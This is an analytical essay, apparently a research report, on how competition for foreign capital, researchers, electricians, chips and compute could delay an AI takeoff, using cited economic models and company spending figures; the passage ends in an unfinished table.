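A country can invest more in AI without investing less in anything else if foreigners lend it the difference. Krugman says this happened in the 1990s, when technology investment soared and other investment rose too because large sums arrived from abroad. He sees no such surge of foreign money in the data for 2026. American Action Forum's *A Quick Refresher on Markets* argues instead that if AI absorbed all the capital in the United States, more would flow in from the rest of the world, and that AI could make capital more expensive for others but could not deprive them of it.

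A country that receives more foreign capital, net of what it sends abroad, must run a larger current account deficit, so changes in the deficit can help show whether a technology boom attracts foreign capital. In *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account*, Fed economists Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff (2026) used data from 1993 to 2019 to estimate the effects of technological advances that companies can exploit only by buying new equipment. A typical advance of this kind raised investment by about 2% over a year and widened the current account deficit by about 0.2% of GDP. If investment is roughly 18% of GDP, the extra investment comes to 0.36% of GDP, and foreigners financed a little over half of it.

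If the same proportion held for AI, investment of 2% of GDP would have widened the deficit by about 1% of GDP. The evidence on this conflicts:

- Horwich (2026), in *Much more than microchips*, finds that AI-related imports have more than doubled since 2023 and are driving the trade deficit up.
- Milesi-Ferretti (2026), in *The Return of Global Imbalances?*, says that the current account deficit has widened sharply since the pandemic, but he lists AI-fuelled investment and share prices as only one cause among several.
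- Di Giovanni (2026), in *Has the AI Boom Impacted the U.S. Current Account?*, concludes that AI has not substantially affected the trade balance, despite the rise in imports of chips and servers.

The third result is the most recent and agrees with Krugman. AI imports can rise sharply without much effect on total imports if Americans buy less of other things from abroad, which would itself be a form of crowding out. Horwich reports that non-AI imports have fallen.

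Importing chips reduces competition for American workers. About 90% of US high-technology equipment comes from abroad, according to Fiori and colleagues, so if equipment is two-thirds of a data centre's cost, about 60% of the money goes on goods that American workers don't make. These purchases use American savings but leave American electricians and builders free for other work. The demand falls instead on Taiwanese and Korean factories, which is one reason the shortage of memory and wafers is worldwide.

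### What could turn the flow against AI

Capital follows expected returns, so it could leave AI if those returns fall. The usual precedent is the telecommunications boom of the 1990s. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, reports that capital spending by listed US telecommunications companies rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then fell to $49 billion in 2002. Spending fell by 60% in those last two years even though internet use kept growing and much of the fibre that companies had laid later became useful.

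A similar fall in purchases of AI chips would roughly stop the growth of compute. Suppose the stock grows 2.6-fold in a year, its recent pace, and 30% of chips again drop out annually. If the stock ends the year at 100, companies must have added about 73. If they bought 60% fewer the next year, they would add 29, while 30 of the old chips would drop out. Better and cheaper chips would somewhat offset the fall, but a lab used to more than doubling its compute each year would notice the difference at once. By contrast, the telecommunications crash left the network largely intact because fibre lasts for decades.

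Marciniak also lists reasons AI may be safer. It already has paying customers, and much of the investment comes from profitable companies with large cash flows, whereas many telecommunications firms had borrowed heavily. Carpinelli and colleagues calculate that the services sold by new data centres could soon add about as much to GDP as companies are spending to expand the centres. That depends on the chips staying busy at current prices, and they name uncertainty about future demand as a risk over the next several years.

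The first sign of weaker AI revenue would probably be slower growth in spending. Bill Dudley, a former president of the New York Fed, expects AI investment to rise by less in 2027 than in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Dudley Sees AI Funding Needs Outlasting Their Growth Boost* (2026). Yet he expects AI's financing needs to keep upward pressure on interest rates, so other borrowers could find borrowing expensive for some time after AI's growth slows.

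To draw capital away from AI, a rival technology would need to offer higher returns and be able to absorb hundreds of billions of dollars. None of the obvious candidates is near that size. McKinsey's *Quantum Technology Monitor* (2025) counted about $2 billion of investment in quantum start-ups in 2024. The Fusion Industry Association, a trade group, counted $2.6 billion for fusion energy companies in the year to July 2025. Marciniak cites a Stanford figure of $33.9 billion for private investment in generative AI alone in 2024. Even if investment in quantum start-ups grew tenfold and all the extra money came from AI, AI would lose $18 billion, or 3% of its $600 billion investment in 2026.

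These small fields haven't obviously suffered either. Investment in quantum start-ups rose by about half in 2024, faster than the 19% rise for generative AI, and fusion funding more than doubled the following year. This is partly because AI makes some of these fields more attractive, since fusion companies can promise power to data centres. Biotechnology funding did fall, but the decline began in 2022, when interest rates rose from near zero and before most of the money for generative AI arrived. Marciniak warns against comparing venture funding with companies' capital spending, which makes up most of AI's $600 billion. That money would otherwise go to share buybacks, offices, warehouses and other software more than to start-ups.

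A government could also redirect capital. American Action Forum criticises a *New York Times* essay that proposed discounted loans for housing, energy infrastructure and other sectors that AI might deprive of capital. But Krugman says that tax rules already subsidise data centres, so some of the flow towards AI reflects policy rather than higher returns. He also doubts that investors can reliably tell which returns are real, and points to the $80 billion that Meta spent on its metaverse virtual world before largely giving it up.

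### Researchers

Whether a shortage of skilled people limits AI depends on the occupation. Machine-learning researchers, chip-factory engineers and electricians have different training, and different employers compete to hire them.

AI researchers have moved from universities to companies in large numbers. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2024* shows that 41% of new AI doctoral graduates in the United States and Canada went to industry in 2011 and 42% to academia. By 2022, 71% went to industry and 20% to academia. Such moves don't reduce the number of people working on AI, and they give researchers access to more chips, but they may reduce the number of researchers later because universities train new ones.

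Marciniak describes a study in which Ahmed and Wahed examined 171,394 papers from 57 computer-science conferences. They found that as deep learning spread, large technology companies and elite universities wrote a growing share of the papers and lower-ranked universities a shrinking share, and that unequal access to compute was an important reason. Industry produced almost 90% of notable AI models in 2024, up from 60% in 2023. Universities that buy AI chips to keep up have less to spend on other laboratories and staff, so AI can draw resources from other sciences even when no scientist changes field.

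Pay for AI researchers has risen with demand. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Such offers mostly move researchers between AI labs, which doesn't increase the total number of AI researchers. Smaller offers to physicists, mathematicians and software engineers do more to increase it. Far fewer people seem to leave AI research for better-paid work in other technologies.

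### Chip engineers and electricians

Movement of chip engineers towards or away from AI is harder to track. Most work for companies such as TSMC and SK Hynix, which supply both AI companies and phone makers, so an engineer can move from phone chips to AI chips without changing employer. Competition for their time mostly follows competition for wafers, which AI chipmakers have been winning. The larger worry is a shortage of engineers overall. *Chipping Away* (2023), by the US Semiconductor Industry Association and Oxford Economics, projected that the American chip industry would need 115,000 more workers by 2030 and might fail to fill about 67,000 of those jobs. Such a shortage would slow the building of all new chip factories, including those for AI chips.

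Construction is the clearest example of AI taking workers from other industries. Goldman's economists found that gross margins on data centre construction were more than double those on non-technology projects, according to Axios. Contractors therefore have good reason to send their crews to data centres first. The major AI companies spent roughly $300 billion in 2025 on things that included specialised labour, according to Liberty Street Economics (2026), a New York Fed publication.

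AI companies can outbid housebuilders for electricians for much the same reason that they can outbid smelters for power. Suppose labour is half the cost of constructing any building, and a shortage raises construction pay by 50%. A house would then cost 25% more, but a data centre would cost only about 8% more, because construction is just a third of its total cost. An electrician's apprenticeship usually lasts four or five years, so in a short takeoff nearly all the extra electricians would have to come from other work.

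Some of the other work electricians do is necessary for AI, such as building substations, power plants and chip factories. If data centres attract electricians with higher pay, utilities may take longer to connect those same data centres to the grid. As with chips, the problem would get worse as AI's share of electricians grew.

### Why one field's boom can slow another

Economists explain where researchers go with the theory of directed technical change, in which researchers and their employers work on whatever technology brings the highest return. Daron Acemoglu, who did much to develop the theory, set it out in *Directed Technical Change* (2002). The return on a technology depends on market size and price. An invention earns more if more people will use it, and a better way to make a good is worth more when that good is scarce and expensive.

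The market-size effect and the price effect can push researchers in opposite directions. The market-size effect is stronger when two technologies are close substitutes, so researchers move to whichever is already ahead. If the technologies are complements, the price effect is stronger, and researchers move to the one that is holding the other back. AI and memory chips are complements, so a 4.5-fold rise in memory prices should encourage research on memory. Some of the people who leave AI research may therefore go to work on its bottlenecks.

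A simplified version of the theory shows how much one field can lose. Let each field's progress be proportional to N^λ, where N is the number of researchers and λ has the same meaning as in Ord's equation, how much extra research adds to progress. Researchers move until the last one to join either field earns the same in both. If a discovery in AI is worth v times as much as one elsewhere, the ratio of AI researchers to others is

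N_AI / N_other = v^(1/(1 − λ))

With λ at 0.5 and v at 1, the two fields have the same number of researchers. If AI discoveries then become twice as valuable, AI's share of the researchers rises to 80%. AI progresses 26% faster than before, and the other field 37% slower. The other field loses more than AI gains because research has diminishing returns.

The result depends on AI's initial share of researchers. If AI started with only 5% of all researchers, the same doubling in value would raise its share to about 17%. AI would progress 87% faster, and research elsewhere would slow by only 7%. Likewise, if the returns to quantum computing doubled, that small field could speed up greatly while taking only a few percent of AI's researchers.

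In practice, people don't move as freely as this. A chemist needs time to learn machine learning, and many scientists would stay in their field even if it paid less. The numbers are estimates of where researchers might end up after several years, so directed technical change is more relevant to the decade before a takeoff than to the takeoff itself.

### When AI does the research

A shortage of researchers matters less if AI can do their work. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that when staff gave its agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46% unaided in October, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to customers.

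How much time this saves depends on the cost of handing over a task and checking the result. Suppose that a researcher spends half an hour on this for each three-hour task, and does the task from scratch whenever the agent fails. The average time the researcher spends per task is then

0.5 + 3 × (1 − success rate) hours

| Success rate | Researcher's time per task | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 23% (March) | 2.8 hours | 1.07× |
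| 46% (October) | 2.1 hours | 1.4× |
| 79% | 1.1 hours | 2.7× |
| 100% | 0.5 hours | 6× |

On these assumptions, the agents were hardly worth using for such tasks in March, but by October they made ten researchers as productive as fourteen. The gain applies only to tasks that staff chose to hand over, presumably the more suitable ones. Failed attempts may still produce something useful, which would make the true saving larger.

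As in GATE, the tasks that only people can do may still limit the rest. If researchers' time limits the number of projects, a lab that loses 10% of its researchers loses about 10% of its research, whether AI does 20% or 90% of the other work. As AI does more, each researcher directs more work, so competitors have more reason to bid for the few people who choose research directions.

OpenAI's median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. That is $600,000 over a year of 250 working days, more than many of the engineers whose work it supplements earn. Part of the competition for people has therefore become competition for compute. If AI comes to do nearly all research, the same will happen in other fields. A drug company that wants more researchers would rent AI agents instead of recruiting biologists, and those agents would need the same chips as AI research.

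Electricians and factory technicians will probably remain scarce for longer, because software agents can't install a transformer or repair a machine in a cleanroom. A takeoff driven by software alone would need few more of these workers, but one that depended on new data centres and chip factories would still be slowed by the shortage, however many researchers AI replaced.

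## Do different kinds and uses of AI hold one another back?

Different uses of AI compete for finished chips, which their owners can quickly reassign, whereas other industries mostly compete with AI for what goes into chips and data centres.

### How developers divide their chips

Few developers publish how they split their chips between research and paying customers, but spending figures for four of them give an idea of the split. The figure for OpenAI's research spending comes from Denain and Wu (2026), *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. The cost of serving OpenAI's customers and the spending breakdowns for the other three companies come from Epoch AI.

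| Developer and period | Research and training | Serving customers | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The Anthropic figures come from December 2025 press reports. They are based on revenue of $4.5 billion, close to the $4.6 billion that *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) takes from the company's audited accounts. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, had little revenue at the time, so research took most of their compute. Customers tend to use a larger share of a developer's compute as sales grow. At OpenAI, research fell from about three-quarters of compute in 2024 to about half in 2025.

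Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives a reason to expect the costs of training and running models to stay roughly similar. A developer can improve a model's answers by training it more or by using more computing for each answer. If running the model cost far more than training it, the developer could save money by training it more, so that each answer needed less computing. The opposite change would save money if training cost far more.

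But final training runs, which produce the models that customers use, are a small part of research at other companies as well as at OpenAI. Denain and Wu estimate that they took 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, on generating training data and on models that the companies never released. (These are shares of spending. Final runs keep chips busier than experiments do, so their share of the actual calculations is probably higher.)

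Most research can wait a few hours when customer demand is high, so a lab can postpone a batch of experiments at midday and run it overnight. Anthropic has also restricted customers, cutting their usage quotas at peak hours and encouraging them to use its models at other times.

The two uses are also becoming harder to separate. Emberson reports in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that OpenAI's researchers are rapidly increasing their use of the company's own AI agents. Those agents need the same kind of computing as customers' agents, so researchers and customers now compete for the same serving capacity.

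### Customers use up chips and pay for more

The next table shows how quickly Anthropic's customers began to cover the cost of its chips. The second-quarter figures come from *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), and the first- and third-quarter figures follow from the growth rates that Strauss and O'Reilly report.

| Period | Revenue | Compute cost | Revenue per dollar of compute |
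|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | $6.8 billion | $0.68 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.8 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.39 |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.07 |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 |

In 2025, Anthropic's revenue was only about two-thirds of what it spent on compute. By the second quarter of 2026, revenue was enough to pay for its compute twice over. Anthropic also seems to use fewer chips per dollar of sales than before. At 2025's ratio of serving costs to revenue, serving the customers who brought in $11.6 billion that quarter would have cost about $7 billion, more than Anthropic spent on all its compute. Higher prices, more efficient models or both could explain the change.

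OpenAI still depends heavily on investors. It lost $21 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13.07 billion, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that the company expects to spend $45 billion more than it takes in during 2026. That is close to the roughly $50 billion OpenAI committed to spend on compute for the year, according to Epoch AI.

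Whether serving customers speeds up or slows down research depends on how long a takeoff lasts. Suppose Anthropic uses a chip to serve customers for a year and earns twice what that year of chip time costs. Research loses one year of chip time now and could gain two years later. Because Anthropic typically contracts for computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, most of the extra chips would arrive near the end of an eighteen-month takeoff or after it. Over five years, research would gain more chip time than it lost.

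A lab can shorten the wait for compute by paying more. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. Strauss and O'Reilly give this spending as one of two main reasons Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter to a loss of $567 million. The other was a $2 billion charge for matching employees' charitable donations with shares.

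### Is demand outgrowing capacity?

If customer demand grows faster than chip supply, labs will find it harder to keep chips for research. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compares demand and supply in tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write. It estimates how many tokens per second all of Nvidia's Blackwell chips could have produced at the end of 2025 if they were running Kimi K2.6, a large model that anyone can download.

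The answer depends on how much material the model has to read for each request. The chips could generate about 20 billion tokens a second if the model had to read 8,000 tokens per request, but only 500 million if it had to read 128,000, as in some long coding sessions. Estimates of demand range from 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second. Capacity is growing about 3.4-fold a year and demand roughly tenfold.

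With short requests and the highest estimate of demand, capacity was five times demand, and at those growth rates demand would catch up in about 18 months. With long requests, demand may already have passed capacity. The calculation overstates capacity by assigning every Blackwell chip to customers and none to research, but it also leaves out other chips, which have about 60% of the world's AI computing power.

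Newer evidence makes a shortage look less certain. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. If capacity kept growing at that pace, the fivefold margin would last about two years instead of 18 months. The Information has also reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental prices, which had been rising in early 2026. If chips become easier to rent, a lab can serve more customers without taking chips from its researchers.

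### Language models and rival approaches

Developers of language models also compete for chips and money with people who are trying other approaches to AI. The computer scientist Sara Hooker has argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better, which she called the hardware lottery. Neural networks were at a disadvantage for decades, until researchers found that graphics cards made for video games ran them well. Chip designers now build processors for the calculations that language models need most. An approach that needs different calculations runs slowly on these chips, so its early results look poor and investors fund it less.

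Money can have a similar effect even when the hardware suits everyone. Epoch AI suggests that labs with a lot of compute may stick to proven methods because failure at their scale is expensive. Labs with little compute have more reason to try risky ideas that might save a lot of it. If so, the labs most willing to try new ideas have the least compute to test them.

The table gives some examples of companies working on other approaches. The figures for the last three come from FutureSearch, a forecasting company.

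| Company | Approach | Money or compute |
|---|---|---|
| Figure | Humanoid robots | More than $1 billion in a 2025 funding round |
| Isomorphic Labs | Models for designing drugs | $600 million raised in 2025 |
| AMI Labs | World models, which learn to predict how a situation will change | $1.03 billion raised in March 2026; no compute contract of a published size by mid-October |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Systems that learn by trial and error | A June 2026 deal with Google Cloud for a large cluster of Nvidia's newest chips |
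| Discovery Loop | Automating scientific research | Forecast of 0.21 gigawatts of computing capacity |

The $1.03 billion that AMI Labs raised would have covered less than ten days of Anthropic's compute bill in the third quarter of 2026. But famous founders can raise much more. Jeff Dean and other prominent AI researchers started Discovery Loop in August 2026. Spencer and Singh estimate that an AI data centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, so the forecast 0.21 gigawatts would cost $8 billion to $11 billion.

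Ineffable Intelligence uses the same kind of Nvidia systems as language-model developers, which suggests that unsuitable hardware isn't its main problem. This is only weak evidence against the hardware lottery, because an approach that ran badly on Nvidia's chips might never have attracted enough money to appear in the table.

Giving chips to language models instead of robots or video slows work in those fields, but it can speed up takeoff because language models do more of the research that improves AI. *The Compute Crunch*, by saanyaojha, says OpenAI shelved its video generator Sora partly to free compute. Specialised fields also benefit, since a robot maker can build on methods that a language-model developer paid to discover.

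Neglecting other approaches slows AI as a whole only if one of them would have done better than language models or taken over when language models stopped improving. Suppose language models have 98% of research compute, a rival approach has 2%, and progress in each is proportional to the square root of its compute. Raising the rival's share to 10% would slow progress in language models by about 4% and make the rival's progress 2.2 times as fast. If language models then stopped improving, and the rival would have needed ten years of work at its old pace, the extra compute would save about five and a half years. The saving would be smaller if language models became good enough at research to develop the rival approach themselves.

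### Dividing the same resources among more firms

Competition between AI companies may speed up progress, even though it divides chips and researchers among more owners. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), from the University of Chicago, reaches this result with a model in which firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Each firm splits its resources between speed, which raises its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the chance of a catastrophe.

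If more firms share a fixed pool of resources, each puts a larger fraction of its share into speed. For example, a single firm with 100 units might put 50 into speed, while four firms with 25 units each might put in 70%, for a total of 70. AGI would then arrive sooner, with fewer resources used to make it safe.

Adding up the firms' speeds makes sense if they try different ideas. If all four run the same experiments, progress depends on the fastest firm, which has only 17.5 units for speed. With λ at 0.5 in the research equation, that firm would progress about 41% more slowly than the single firm. So dividing the pool could speed up or slow down progress, depending on how much work the firms duplicate.

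The model also has a critical market size, above which the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for a firm. Firms still race above that size. Dziuda explains in an article from the university's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it raced, so the firm may as well try to win.

In the same model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, so an industry that took chips or power from AI firms would delay it. Losing those resources would also reduce the risk of catastrophe if many firms were racing, but could increase it if only a few were, because they would have fewer resources for safety.

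### When labs stop learning from one another

How much work firms duplicate depends partly on how much they share. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, studies the effect of sharing with a reproduction number like the one epidemiologists use:

R = χa/σ

Here a is how strongly better AI raises research productivity, χ is the fraction of that gain that carries over to the next AI system, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. Each improvement leads to a larger one if R is above 1, and the effects fade if R is below 1.

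Labs that learn from one another have a joint reproduction number (R). For two identical labs, it is the sum of each lab's own R and what it gains from the other. If each has an R of 0.7 and gains 0.4 from the other, the joint number is 1.1. Because this is above 1, the two labs together can sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone. But if only one lab learns from the other, the joint number is no higher than the larger of their individual numbers.

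Burtsev simulates three ways of organising AI research. He places AGI halfway between today's AI and the limit of current methods, and superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) 80% of the way to that limit. The delay in his simulations is the time an advance takes to make further research more productive.

| Scenario | Research effort | Delay | Years to AGI | Further years to superintelligence |
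|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed labs | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Open network | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Global competition | 1.2 | 1 year | 9.0 | 4.5 |

AGI arrives first under global competition because the rival blocs put in 50% more effort than the open network does, and effort helps immediately, whereas feedback from AI to research takes time to build up. Without any feedback, Burtsev's equation gives 20 years to AGI under global competition and 30 in the open network. Superintelligence would then take another 60 and 90 years, respectively.

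Feedback shortens the time to AGI by a factor of about two under global competition and three in the open network. It shortens the later climb to superintelligence far more, by factors of about 13 and 32. Research is much harder by then, so progress depends mostly on feedback. The open network has more feedback because each lab's advances help the others. A one-year delay also matters more when the whole climb takes only a few years. The open network reaches AGI nine months after the competing blocs but reaches superintelligence ten months before them.

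These numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. Because the scenarios differ in effort and delay as well as sharing, they don't show the separate effect of sharing. Still, the shorter climb in the open network doesn't depend on the exact level of effort. If effort there fell from 0.8 to 0.6, the climb would take at most a third longer, for a total of about 3.8 years, still shorter than under global competition.

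A good deal of knowledge spreads even between closed labs. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models anyone can download have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026. Some followers learn directly from the leaders' products. Denain and Wu write that, according to Anthropic, MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude models to train its own. Such copying helps followers catch up but does little to speed up the leaders. Leaders benefit more when followers publish useful methods, as DeepSeek has done.

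None of the three scenarios includes a shortage of chips, which Burtsev examines separately. He assumes that superintelligence needs 100 times as much compute as AGI. Chips slow progress from AGI to superintelligence if developers reach AGI with only twice the compute they need, but not if they have eight times what they need. If four labs split the larger stock equally, each would have only twice what it needed.

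Burtsev assumes that compute grows only 28% a year. If it grew 2.6-fold a year, as it has recently, each of those four labs would still need about four years for the remaining 50-fold increase, which is longer than the open network's entire rise.

### What one developer can decide alone

A developer can end the competition for compute between its customers and its researchers by raising prices, cutting quotas or turning customers away. It would lose revenue, which some labs could bear for a while. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). With no revenue, it could pay for more than three years of compute at its third-quarter rate of spending, or a little over a year if that spending kept growing fourfold annually. Salaries and other costs would shorten this. Chips it had already ordered would keep arriving in the meantime.

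OpenAI would run out of money sooner, since it uses up cash quickly even with its current revenue. A lab that rents its chips also can't fully control how many it gets. According to Forlini, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply its compute, might put their own needs first.

Managers can also choose between approaches within their own company, as OpenAI did with Sora. But they can't redirect other companies' investors, and designing chips for a neglected approach would take years. Competition between approaches could therefore last throughout a takeoff, but it would slow the takeoff only if language models stopped improving.

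No single firm can end the race between AI companies. In the Chicago model, a firm's competitors would slow down too if it could convincingly commit to moving more cautiously. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will slow development only as part of an industry-wide effort. Nor can a lab that publishes its own discoveries make its competitors publish theirs. Duplicated work and secrecy could therefore slow AI research throughout a takeoff, whereas a lab with enough cash could take its chips back from customers at the start.

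## How many months could competition add to a takeoff?

Estimating how many months a chip shortage would add to a takeoff requires a takeoff model that includes dates. The economist Li Gan published one in late 2026, in a series of papers on how labs and governments could reduce the risk of catastrophe. The model's equations give the length of a takeoff for any amount of research compute.

### Gan's baseline

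The takeoff again runs from AI that fully automates coding (the Automated Coder) to AI that dominates top human experts. The model leaves out the later step to superintelligence, which the widest definition of takeoff would include.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, capability F rises from 0 at the first milestone to 1 at the second, at a pace of

dF/dt = φ(F) × (x × K)^0.5

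K is a lab's total compute, which doubles every six months, and x is the share that goes into making AI more capable. The exponent of 0.5 means that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace. φ(F) is the productivity of research that uses models of capability F, and it rises tenfold from start to end. The baseline lab puts half its compute into this research and finishes in 18 months, reaching the halfway point after about 15.

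The 18 months come from a worked example in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which describes its authors as highly uncertain about takeoff speed. Gan assumed the square root, the tenfold rise and the lab's division of compute. The growth rate is on the fast side. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that Anthropic's compute spending doubled about every six months from mid-2025 to mid-2026, a fourfold annual rate, whereas the world's AI compute recently grew 2.6-fold a year.

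### From lost chips to lost months

Better models speed up research, and the speedup at each level of capability is the same in every case. The chips therefore have to supply the same total amount of research effort in every case. The baseline lab supplies it in 18 months because its stock of chips keeps growing. With only its initial chips, it would need about 32 months.

If a lab has a research share x instead of the baseline share x₀, the length of its takeoff T, in months, follows from

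2^(T/12) = 1 + √(x₀/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

Suppose competition takes 90% of the lab's research compute throughout. Then x₀/x is 10, and its square root is 3.16. The last bracket is 1.83, so the right-hand side is 1 + 3.16 × 1.83, or 6.78. This equals 2^2.76, so T is 12 × 2.76, or about 33 months. With a tenth of the research compute, the lab would finish only 15 months later than it would have without competition.

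Gan's published result for half the research compute is 22.1 months. The other figures in the table are new calculations with the same equations, but the first and last columns replace the square root with other exponents. The baseline is still 18 months in each column.

| Change from the baseline | Exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.5 (Gan) | Exponent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less research compute | 18.4 | 18.6 | 18.8 |
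| One third less | 19.7 | 20.3 | 21.1 |
| Half | 20.9 | 22.1 | 23.4 |
| 90% less | 29.0 | 33.1 | 36.9 |
| Compute grows 2.6-fold a year | 19.6 | 20.5 | 22.1 |
| Compute doubles every year | 20.8 | 22.5 | 26.0 |
| Compute grows 1.8-fold a year | 21.3 | 23.4 | 28.1 |
| Compute doesn't grow | 25.0 | 31.7 | 60.6 |

Phone makers' demand for wafers falls near the top of the table. A quarter of their 3-nanometre wafers would increase AI's supply by roughly a tenth, and a lab that went without that extra tenth throughout would finish about 18 days late. The delay is more than five months in the 1.8-fold row, which uses the illustrative growth rate for a world where AI can't take any more chips or factory capacity from other uses.

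A permanent loss of chips causes only a limited delay because compute keeps growing. With compute doubling every six months, a lab with half the chips always has the compute it would otherwise have had six months earlier. It would finish six months late if it did no research during those six months, but it does some, so the delay is shorter. By the same reasoning, losing 90% of its chips would delay it by at most about 20 months, the time compute takes to grow tenfold. If compute grew only 1.8-fold a year, losing half would delay it by up to 14 months.

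Most of the delay comes early. A lab with half the research compute starts at 71% of the baseline pace and ends at 90%, because by then it has more chips than the baseline lab had at the same capability. By the halfway point, it has built up 3.7 months of its four-month delay. AI Futures Project also finds, using its own model, that limiting research to a constant share of compute gains most of the extra time at relatively low capability levels.

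A shortage that begins during the takeoff matters even less. If compute grew as in the baseline for a year and then stopped growing, the takeoff would last just over 19 months. In the earlier example where labs reached a ceiling on their share after a year, and their compute then tripled annually instead of quadrupling, the takeoff would last about six days longer than in the baseline.

### How far the answer depends on the assumptions

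The square root makes only a modest difference when the loss of chips is constant. If the pace were proportional to compute, halving research compute would add 5.4 months instead of 4.1. The limit of six months would be the same, since it depends only on how quickly compute grows. The exponent matters far more when compute growth slows. With no growth, the takeoff lasts 25 months at an exponent of 0.3 and five years at an exponent of 1. The exponent plays the same role as λ in Ord's equation, and nobody has measured λ well.

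Once the baseline is set at 18 months, the tenfold rise in productivity affects how the progress is spread over those months, but not the totals.

The length of the baseline has a larger effect. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* reports that the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for this stretch range from 9 to 18 months, and the 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years. The next table uses the square root to show how many months competition would add to takeoffs of different lengths.

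| Baseline takeoff | Half the research compute | Growth of 1.8-fold a year instead of fourfold | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | +2.7 | +1.4 | +5.0 |
| 18 months | +4.1 | +5.4 | +12.2 |
| 36 months | +5.4 | +20 | +31 |

The delay from losing half the chips levels off at six months, but the delay from slower growth keeps increasing because each year of slow growth leaves the lab further behind. Slower growth therefore adds little delay to a nine-month takeoff, but it adds far more to a three-year takeoff than losing half the chips does.

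The model leaves out several things that could change these numbers. Its compute grows at a fixed rate whatever the lab earns, so losing customers has no effect on later purchases. It has only one kind of research compute, although chips for experiments may be much harder to replace than chips that run AI researchers. It also doesn't include the time a lab spends waiting for a training run to finish.

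### A forecast that depends on compute growth

Another model makes progress depend much more heavily on growth in compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, forecast METR's time horizon, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete half the time. They assume that better algorithms come only from experiments, so extra researchers, human or artificial, achieve nothing without extra chips. Ideas also get harder to find. In the long run, algorithmic efficiency then grows in proportion to the growth of experimental compute, and

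growth of time horizon = c × growth of compute

where c is a constant that they estimate from OpenAI's record between 2018 and 2025. If compute growth halves, so does growth in the time horizon.

The equation holds only if, for a given set of algorithms, the time horizon rises as a fixed power of training compute. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of openly available models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in size but were built with nearly the same methods. A single slope accounted for about 91% of the variation within each family and benchmark, or 95% after adjusting for how efficiently each model had used its training compute. The relationship levelled off somewhat among the largest models, and the researchers don't consider the test decisive.

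They then used OpenAI's own projections, in which its compute growth slows from about 2028. On those projections, AI would reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and 80% reliability would be delayed by seven years. The delay is longer for 80% reliability because more of the progress towards it happens after compute growth has slowed.

These delays are much longer than Gan's. If compute doubled every year instead of every six months, a time horizon that had been doubling every seven months would double every fourteen. Going from day-long tasks to month-long tasks would take about five years instead of two and a half. In Gan's model, the same slowdown adds less than five months to an 18-month takeoff. There, a fixed stock of chips keeps producing progress, and better AI makes those chips more productive, whereas in the model by Whitfill and colleagues, progress eventually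 stops if compute stops growing. But the two models give similar results for a constant loss of chips. Permanently halving compute that doubles every six months would delay the forecast time horizons by six months without changing their growth rate.

The forecast by Whitfill and colleagues assumes there will be no software-only takeoff, so it would no longer apply if one began. It is therefore most useful for the years before takeoff, when people still do much of the research, and for a takeoff in which experiments remain the bottleneck.

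### Starting late and climbing slowly

Competition for chips in those earlier years could delay the start of a takeoff without lengthening the takeoff itself, and could even shorten it. The table shows three cases calculated with Gan's equations, counting months from when the takeoff would otherwise have begun.

| Case | Takeoff starts | Climb takes | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|---|
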